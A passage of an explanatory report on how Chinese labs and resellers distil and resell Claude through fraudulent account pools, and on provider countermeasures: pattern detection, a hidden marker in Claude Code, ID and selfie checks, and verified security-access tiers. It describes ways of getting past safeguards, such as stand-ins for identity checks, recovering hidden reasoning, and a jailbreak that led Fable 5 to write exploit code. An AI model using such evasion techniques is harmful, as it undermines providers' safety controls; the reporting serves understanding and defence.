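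Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts are among the 24,000.

### Finding a pool by its pattern

A single request in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. But variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

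DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, and the timing of their requests was coordinated. Reusing a card is easier for a pool operator than finding a new one for every account. Spreading requests evenly across the pool with software keeps each account below its usage limit. It also makes the accounts speed up and slow down together, while real customers start and stop work at different times. MiniMax's traffic was also coordinated. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

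Many honest customers will match a pool on one of these points, but few will match it on several. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts. One in 1,000 uses a prompt like the suspicious one, one in 100 pays in a similar way, and one in 20 is active in the same hours. The prompt alone would match 1,000 honest accounts. If the three traits are independent, only one honest account in two million would have all three, so the provider would probably flag nobody by mistake.

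The traits are not always independent. Students on the same course may send the same prompt in the same hour from accounts their university pays for. The provider can't simply exempt university accounts, because Anthropic lists educational accounts among those fraudsters most often exploit.

Evidence that one operator runs a pool also doesn't show who is using it. Anthropic says it identified the three labs with high confidence, partly from data attached to the requests. This data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a stake in it, since it competes with the three labs and uses the findings to argue for American export controls on advanced chips.

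### The White House memo and the Alibaba allegation

In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using tens of thousands of accounts to distil American models. The White House promised to share information about such campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that labs relying on distillation may fall behind as detection improves. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry the Chinese labs.

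In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, of an even larger campaign. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) puts the alleged campaign at about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It therefore continued for six weeks after the White House memo.

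In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and described campaigns by six other Chinese labs, including Xiaomi and Zhipu. The table compares cases for which Anthropic has disclosed the numbers of both exchanges and accounts. The averages in the last column assume that every account was active throughout. If Anthropic banned some accounts and the operators replaced them, the daily average per active account was higher.

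| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
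| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, extraction of Claude's reasoning | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |

Someone who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests a day, so a daily limit low enough to stop most of these accounts would also stop many honest customers. Even 860 requests a day might not stand out among customers who leave AI agents running. The volume is suspicious only when the provider adds up requests across the accounts, which requires linking them first.

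Anthropic linked the nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's pools and banned them. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a ban aimed at one lab could briefly interrupt others, but the labs could also share a replacement pool.

### Responses to the accusations

Alibaba had not answered Global Times's request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to the secrecy, the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission.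 Tian's point doesn't address those objections. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of training on purchased Claude conversations.

Others questioned whether Anthropic was in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) compared the February accusation with Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison is a fair challenge to Anthropic's moral standing, but it has no bearing on whether the labs used the accounts.

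In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They name six companies, including all four that Anthropic had accused by June, and say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory is only partly independent support, since Anthropic had been sharing its technical findings with the authorities. It also contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

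The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They also recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries, because the labs spread their requests over all of them. A more troubling recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. This would make the stolen data less useful without prompting the operator to open new accounts. But a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal.

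Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful for distillation, regardless of who is asking. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which means honest users lose the full text too. The labs have found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning, so this measure has not stopped them either.

Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's researchers switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, both of which they considered less well safeguarded. Fable's safeguards protected it without depending on a ban, but the campaign continued on other models.

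### China's resale market

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the labs are only a small part of the resale market, and that Anthropic and the White House both mistook the resellers for something a few labs had set up to extract American models. Professors, students, programmers, companies and hobbyists use the same services, which advertise openly on shopping sites and social media. Resellers are generally illegal in China too, because they offer AI services without registering them, but the authorities rarely punish small ones.

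The market has several layers, and most participants work in only one or two. Suppliers provide bulk accounts, foreign phone numbers, payment cards and people willing to pass identity checks. Resellers, also called transfer stations, combine these into a service, replace accounts as Anthropic closes them and take payment through Chinese apps. Their customers include individual developers, companies that build Claude into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale.

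Resellers commonly charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1, or about 14% of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. Some charge 10% or even 5%. Besides farming free credits, they resell other people's unused allowances, exploit educational and corporate discounts, and split flat-rate subscriptions among several users. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards and cost the reseller almost nothing. Qian found no reliable way to tell what share of accounts these make up.

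Chinese developers describe two other ways resellers make money. A reseller can secretly use a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. It can also keep the customer's conversations and sell them as training data, and several developers told Qian that the real profit comes from these sales. Conversations with a coding assistant are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems and solutions that a person has accepted.

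Qian relied on informal conversations, online discussions and desk research, and she could not confirm that resellers systematically sell these records. Anthropic's September report later supported part of the claim. It says that SenseTime trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, which had collected them through intermediaries, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or any other Chinese company, so Anthropic believes its purpose is to collect conversations.

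A lab that buys records this way needs no accounts of its own. The prompts come from ordinary people doing real work, so they lack the repetition that exposes a distillation campaign. Anthropic would have to find the reseller instead, and couldn't tell from the requests alone whether anyone was saving them.

### Why the provider sees the reseller

A reseller's customer changes a setting so that their software sends requests to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's. The reseller picks an account from its pool, forwards the request under that account's credentials and passes the answer back. Anthropic sees the reseller's internet connection and the details on the pooled account. Only the reseller sees the customer's own connection and payment details. Anthropic also receives the text of the request, but that text may not identify its author.

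An identity check would not reveal who sent the request, as with a stolen key. But it can make resale more expensive, and Anthropic now sometimes requires one when it suspects an account is reselling Claude.

In some cases the person asking doesn't know that Claude is involved. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and showing those customers its answers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of the customers was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose internal code and working passwords ended up with an American provider. Anthropic had no relationship with these customers, and banning them would have made no sense.

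Misuse is also harder to judge when a reseller's customers share an account. In another case, Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-linked laboratory. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had drafted the application in about an hour. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to equipment that a banned account farm had also used, which helped identify the supplier but not the other customers.

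### What happens to customers after a ban

Suppose a reseller serves 5,000 customers from a pool of 1,000 accounts. If Anthropic bans 100 of them, the reseller's software can send the requests through the other 900. Each then carries about 11% more traffic, and the customers may not notice. If Anthropic bans all 1,000, the customers lose access until the reseller refills the pool or they switch to another reseller. Public lists rank the main resellers by price and reliability, and Qian says suppliers can get a new reseller running within hours.

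Anthropic's September report describes one such case, an online platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to American models. Some of them worked on making a virus more transmissible. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the researchers could still reach Claude through other companies that had access to it. The platform switched to more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

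Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban the accounts together. The operator then has to replace a whole pool at once, but the accounts keep working while Anthropic investigates.

Repeated bans can also push up the reseller's price. Suppose an account costs the reseller $5 and supplies $100 worth of tokens before Anthropic bans it. A reseller charging 14% of the official rate takes in $14. If Anthropic bans the account after $20 worth, the reseller takes in $2.80 and loses money. To break even, it would have to charge 25% of the official rate, which is still a large discount.

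Students and hobbyists are the customers most likely to give up as prices rise, because an AI lab or a criminal can usually pay more. People in China also can't switch to buying from Anthropic at the official price. Many of them want Claude for ordinary work, but they break Anthropic's rules by using it where they live. Qian, for example, writes in her acknowledgements that she is grateful she can still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN.

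### An audit of 17 "shadow APIs"

Some of these customers are scientists, and they may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Germany and Canada, examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to other companies' models in restricted regions without disclosing how they obtain it.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 whose authors had published their code. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same services in other published code and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Only one of the services had a valid company registration in China, and individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished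 writing.

They tested three of the 17 in depth, chosen partly for their popularity. Between September and December 2025, they requested eight models from each, making 24 combinations, or endpoints. They asked the endpoints and the official versions the same questions in mathematics, science, medicine and law, and tried to get harmful answers from some of them. They also used a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to selected questions with those of known models.

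Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test because their answers resembled those of a different model. At two services, answers sold as GPT-5 looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In a trial with models the researchers had set up, the test was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models. At that rate, it should produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so substitution is the most likely explanation for most of the failures.

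Some of the matches are puzzling, however. In four of the 11 failures, the answers looked like those of a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, whereas a cheating reseller would be expected to substitute a cheaper one. The supposed GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 in a hard mathematics competition, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The resellers may have used a stronger model that the test could not identify. The test is therefore better evidence that something was wrong than of which model a service supplied.

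The most striking fall in quality was on a medical exam, where Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions correctly and the versions from the three resellers only about 37%. All three endpoints passed the fingerprint test, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have supplied the real model with its reasoning turned down to save money. Qian instead cites the result as an example of model swapping, and says that the researchers audited all 17 services.

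The researchers found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. One service charged the full official price for the doubtful GPT-5, and another charged 9% more than OpenAI for a model that looked like a small Chinese one. These customers were paying for access from a restricted region more than for a discount.

The safety tests gave mixed results. With one method of disguising harmful requests, the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than Google's own version. With another, one reseller's GPT-5 mini scored twice as high for harmfulness as the official model, although both scores were very low. A safety study that used a reseller could therefore make a model look more or less safe than it is. Substitution also limits what American providers can see, because requests that a reseller answers with a downloaded model never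 reach them.

The researchers do not extend these findings to the other 14 services, and the market may have changed since 2025. They do not blame scientists for using resellers, given regional restrictions and high prices. They recommend that authors disclose and test the service they used, and that providers offer cheaper or sponsored access for research where export rules allow.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

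Anthropic tried to identify resellers through Claude Code, a programming assistant that customers run on their own computers. The program prepares each request before a reseller receives it, so it can detect details of the customer's setup that Anthropic's servers can't. In spring 2026, Anthropic had the program hide some of these details in the requests.

A Reddit user exposed the marker at the end of June. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), the program had included it since a version released on 2 April, but the release notes did not mention it. Schmalbach inspected the code independently and found the marker still present on 30 June (*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, 2026).

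The check applied only when a customer had set Claude Code to connect to a server other than Anthropic's. It compared that server's address with a concealed list of 147 internet domains and 11 keywords, which covered large Chinese technology companies, Chinese AI labs and services that appeared to resell Claude. It also checked whether the computer's clock was set to a mainland Chinese time zone. It recorded the results as changes few people would notice to the punctuation and date format in a line stating the day's date.

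If the reseller forwarded the text unchanged, Anthropic could read the marker whichever account the request came through. It could then link accounts that shared no card or phone number. But the marker didn't identify the customer, and a match didn't prove that the customer was using a reseller. Companies also route Claude Code through their own servers for legitimate reasons, so an employee travelling in Shanghai could have triggered the time-zone signal. The code didn't look for VPNs, so it would have missed someone in China who used one to connect directly to Anthropic.

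Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the marker was an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker. The explanation is plausible given the campaigns Anthropic had reported in February, but his statement included no figures on how many resellers the marker had exposed or how many customers it had flagged by mistake.

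The Reddit user called the secret transmission a fundamental violation of trust. Claude Code can read a customer's files and run commands on their computer, so customers have to trust it to do only what Anthropic says it does. The user also doubted that the marker was useful, because a skilled operator could easily get around it. Schmalbach accepted that Anthropic had good reasons to look for resellers, and considered "spyware" too strong a word. He objected to the concealment and argued that Anthropic could have blocked unsupported services openly or told customers that requests might contain information about how they were routed.

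Telling customers about the marker would have made it less useful, since resellers could then have looked for it and removed it. Anthropic could have disclosed the general practice without the exact signal, but even that would have given resellers a reason to search. Once the code was public, the marker was of little use against a careful reseller. Shihipar said the next day's release would remove it completely.

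## Passport-and-selfie checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, the same month it put the hidden marker into Claude Code, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Persona, a San Francisco identity verification company, runs the check, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. OpenAI had introduced a document check for organisations that use its API a year earlier. Both companies now also use identity checks to decide who may use their models for security work that they block on ordinary accounts.

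### Anthropic's check

Anthropic can request the check for restricted capabilities, routine checks, or "other safety and compliance measures", and the last category could cover almost any account. In June, Thariq Shihipar described a narrower use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. He said the check gave a "small subset of users" a way to appeal after Anthropic had flagged their accounts for possible violations but not banned them. Claude had tens of millions of monthly users, so even 1% of them would have been hundreds of thousands of people.

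Anthropic accepts unexpired passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, and the user must have the physical document in hand. It refuses photocopies and screenshots, which are easy to alter. It also refuses digital driving licences. Many of these carry the issuer's cryptographic signature and are harder to forge than plastic licences, but the checker cannot test the signature from a photo of a phone screen.

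Persona's software turns the selfie into a set of facial measurements, called a facial geometry template, and compares it with the photo on the document. Services like this accept the match if the two are similar enough. They usually run a liveness test too, which looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a mask, a photo or a recording.

Persona keeps the images. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images. In June 2026, Anthropic also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. By November, it described the permitted uses as providing and supporting verification and fraud prevention, and it is unclear whether that wording still allows such improvements. Neither version specifies a retention period.

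Someone who fails the check can try again several times and then ask Anthropic's staff for help. Passing doesn't protect an account from a ban. Anthropic's June rules listed being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location among the reasons for banning a user after verification, so a flagged user who complies may hand over the evidence for a ban. Banned users can appeal through a separate form.

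### The July 2026 privacy policy

Anthropic added the check to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. The changes apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, published the old and new wording side by side. A new category, Verification Data, covers the image of the document, details such as its number and the user's date of birth, the selfie or video, the facial template and the result of the check.

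The policy cites consent as a legal basis when people choose to verify themselves with biometric data. In Illinois, for example, a company that collects facial geometry without consent faces penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation.

The policy also lists Verification Data among the information Anthropic uses to prevent and investigate abuse, which would let the company compare a new user's document with those of people it has banned. On its help page, however, Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who the user is. Anthropic may consider checking for an earlier ban part of confirming identity, but it does not explain the difference.

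Anthropic may now share personal data with the police or others if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. This is a modest extension of the old policy, which already allowed disclosure to protect someone's safety. Anthropic can also now obtain a verified name to disclose, which is a larger change than the new wording.

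Many users objected to the policy. Some distrusted Persona because Founders Fund, a venture firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer had said during an earlier, similar dispute at the chat service Discord that Thiel had no role in running Persona. Other users worried that their documents would leak.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

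In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer complained that the limit ignored people who run several businesses. The developer also expected the biometric data to end up for sale if OpenAI's partner went bankrupt.

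OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each individual to verifying one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. Under the earlier 90-day rule, an account farmer could have used one willing person to verify four or five organisations within a year, but now needs a new person for each. Anthropic has not announced a comparable limit.

OpenAI has to recognise a person who comes back with a different document, such as a driving licence instead of a passport, to enforce the new limit. It does not disclose how it does this. Matching names and dates of birth would catch most repeat attempts, but two people can have the same name and date of birth.

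OpenAI accepts some documents that Anthropic does not mention, such as residence permits. It may also verify a business by checking its official registration or tax records. People who fail OpenAI's check have less recourse than those who fail Anthropic's, because OpenAI's staff cannot override or explain the result. But they keep the access they already had, whereas a flagged Claude user who can't pass may lose their account.

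### What a check can establish

To enforce bans, a provider needs to know more than whether a passport is genuine. The table separates four claims that a check might support.

| Claim | How a provider can test it | What can defeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| The document is real | Software looks for signs of forgery | A good forgery |
| The person matches the document | Face comparison and liveness test | A lookalike or a convincing fake face |
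| The person has no banned account | Comparison with records of banned users | A stand-in, or a ban on an account the provider never verified |
| The person will control the account later | Repeated checks, or a login device that is hard to copy | Sale, sharing or theft of the account |

A forger who puts their own photo on a false document will match it, so even an excellent face check can't make up for a weak document check. If a passport is stolen, the document is real, so the provider has to notice that the face doesn't match.

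A stand-in recruited to verify an account for a buyer passes both the document and selfie checks, because the document and the face are genuine. Suppliers in China's resale market offer stand-ins as a service. If the provider has banned the buyer, it will find no record of the ban under the stand-in's name. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person makes stand-ins more expensive but does not help OpenAI recognise them.

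A buyer can avoid the identity check by taking over an account that has already passed it. The original owner may have verified the account honestly and used it for months. The provider then has to notice that the user has changed, as it would with a stolen account, but a seller, unlike a theft victim, has no reason to report it.

### How often document and face checks fail

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document checkers at a Maryland laboratory, using genuine documents from Maryland and California and forgeries supplied through its own investigators. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, six of the seven fell short of the department's minimum standard because they accepted too many forgeries, rejected too many genuine documents, or did both.

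One checker rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another accepted just under 5.7% of forgeries, which met the standard. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries.

DHS did not name the vendors in these results, so they don't show how well Persona performs. The documents came from two American states, so the results are also a poor guide to how well software recognises passports from other countries. In an earlier DHS test of 12 document checkers, performance varied with the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the ID, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%.

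In the cost model, suppose a forged document costs $20 and each attempt has an independent chance of success. The forger would spend about $145 per verified account against a checker that accepts 13.8% of forgeries, and about $350 against one that accepts 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, because a checker that rejects a forgery once will probably reject it again. If a stand-in costs $40, the invented price used earlier for stolen accounts, the forger would do better to hire one, and improving the document checker would achieve little.

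Face comparison did much better in the 2025 tests. Ten of 16 systems met the minimum standard, and five met the department's stricter goals. *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, published by the vendor Paravision, reports that its system wrongly matched 26 pairs in nearly eight million comparisons between different people, about one in 300,000. The other systems that met the goals made between 60 and 146 such mistakes. Paravision is advertising its own result, but it took part in a government test.

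Liveness tests varied too. The best of 18 systems let through none of the fake faces, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. This result covers only the kinds of fakes the laboratory tried.

These false-match rates are for comparing one face with one document. Searching for a face among many banned users produces more false matches because each comparison adds another chance of error. If a provider compared every newcomer with 10,000 banned people at Paravision's rate, about 3% of honest newcomers would wrongly match somebody. With the system that made 146 mistakes, about 17% would. Comparing document details first would avoid most of these false matches.

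### Verified access to security capabilities

Models that find and exploit software flaws are useful to both defenders and attackers, so a provider that blocks requests for this work from everyone also hinders defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer verified access, which gives users who pass a check capabilities withheld from others. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic moved from one level of access to three in October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

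| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming reported flaws |
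| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic requires more of applicants for riskier types of access. An individual applying for Defense Access must have a paid plan, complete an identity check and describe the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A company applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that it runs background checks and provide evidence such as professional certifications or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government.

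Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It also keeps its biology safeguards in place, so a penetration tester who qualifies for the highest tier gets no extra help with biological viruses. OpenAI reserves its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red organisations that it has approved separately.

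Both companies also try to keep access with the people they approved. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, which holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. If a member removes the last qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw access and require a new identity check. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than the deadline given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key is a strong defence against infostealers, because a stolen password is no longer enough to sign in, but a weaker one against account sales, because the owner can hand over the key with the account.

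Anthropic focuses on API keys. Until 15 December 2026, organisations with Defense Access may use only keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. After that date, these organisations may not use API keys at all. Red Team workspaces must already turn them off. Anthropic recommends a system that gives an organisation's software short-lived credentials instead.

OpenAI forbids members to resell access or relay outsiders' requests. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security company offers its clients, and does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model directly. A reseller would therefore break the rules even if it had passed an identity check under its real name.

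Monitoring continues after approval. OpenAI may still block or slow a request, or send it to another model. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, though organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without data retention. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support such review, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

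Verification also produces mistakes. OpenAI found a fault in its own process, removed access from the affected individual members of Daybreak Blue and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It has not said what the fault was. In a forum post titled *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI refused them access even though they had passed Persona's check, and that its support staff could not help. The researcher said Anthropic had approved them instantly. OpenAI also weighs factors other than identity, so the refusal may not have been a fault, but the researcher had no way to find out.

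### Why check only a few users

The simplest argument for checking only high-risk users is that any identity check wrongly rejects some honest people. Suppose a provider has 50 million users and its document check wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. Checking everyone would turn away 2.5 million people. Checking only 20,000 applicants for security access would turn away 1,000, few enough for staff to review each case. Those who pass also get security access in return for showing their documents, and everyone else can keep using the model without giving up their privacy.

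When there are few applicants, a provider can also ask for better evidence than a passport, which doesn't show why somebody wants to write an exploit. A security testing company can show its certifications and name the client who authorised the work. An impostor would find it harder to obtain these credentials and a client's authorisation than to find someone else to take the selfie.

Verified access also helps against someone who needs only a few answers and may get them before being banned. If the model refuses the dangerous request on every unverified account, opening ten more doesn't help. Verified access works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, since someone who loses it can't quickly replace it.

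How well these checks work depends on the safeguards for unverified users. The malware developers in OpenAI's threat reports got useful code by asking for pieces that looked harmless, and an identity check on a higher tier would not have stopped them. Real security professionals can also misuse their access. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse and relies on vetting and safeguards together.

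### Open-weight models as a limit on access controls

Providers can check identities only for models they control. Anyone can download open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen and run them without an account, so the value of verified access depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap for earlier open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

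The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

Open-weight models can already do some of the work that providers restrict. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. That is far more than a throwaway account costs, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

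Downloadable models may also refuse less. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its answers weren't necessarily useful, but a developer can't add refusals to copies that people have already downloaded.

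Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that this progress has overtaken the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos models. That is a good argument against treating access controls as permanent, but a weaker one against using them to gain time. If defenders get a new capability six months before most attackers, they can find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find first, and the same can happen with the next model. The advantage is smaller for products whose owners rarely install updates.

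Slow approvals use up part of this lead. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is making reviews take longer. A company that waited a month would lose about 15% of a six-and-a-half-month lead. Account pools can shorten the lead too. If the distillation that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu helped improve the GLM models, poor control of ordinary accounts has made it less effective to restrict access to verified ones.

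As open-weight models catch up, a provider can reserve identity checks for abilities those models still lack. Once anyone can download a model with a given ability, requiring a passport for that ability burdens honest users and barely hinders a capable attacker. OpenAI's tiers already differ by model. Daybreak Blue gives individuals fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but getting fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra requires the stricter vetting of Daybreak Red.

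## Checks by nationality

A passport shows its holder's nationality as well as their name. Nationality became an issue for Claude users twice in 2026. In June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two new Claude models. Anthropic didn't know its users' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. In October, Russians living abroad reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they showed their passports.

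### What the June order required

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

The main requirement was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. The rule also covered transfers within the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

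The order therefore imposed a licence requirement, but it did not require Anthropic to check anyone's identity or cut off Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls based on users' nationality, but that was its own inference about how to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as a suspension of access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, which was the immediate effect because Anthropic had no licence. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut out everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

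### The security concern and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The company believed the order was a response to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

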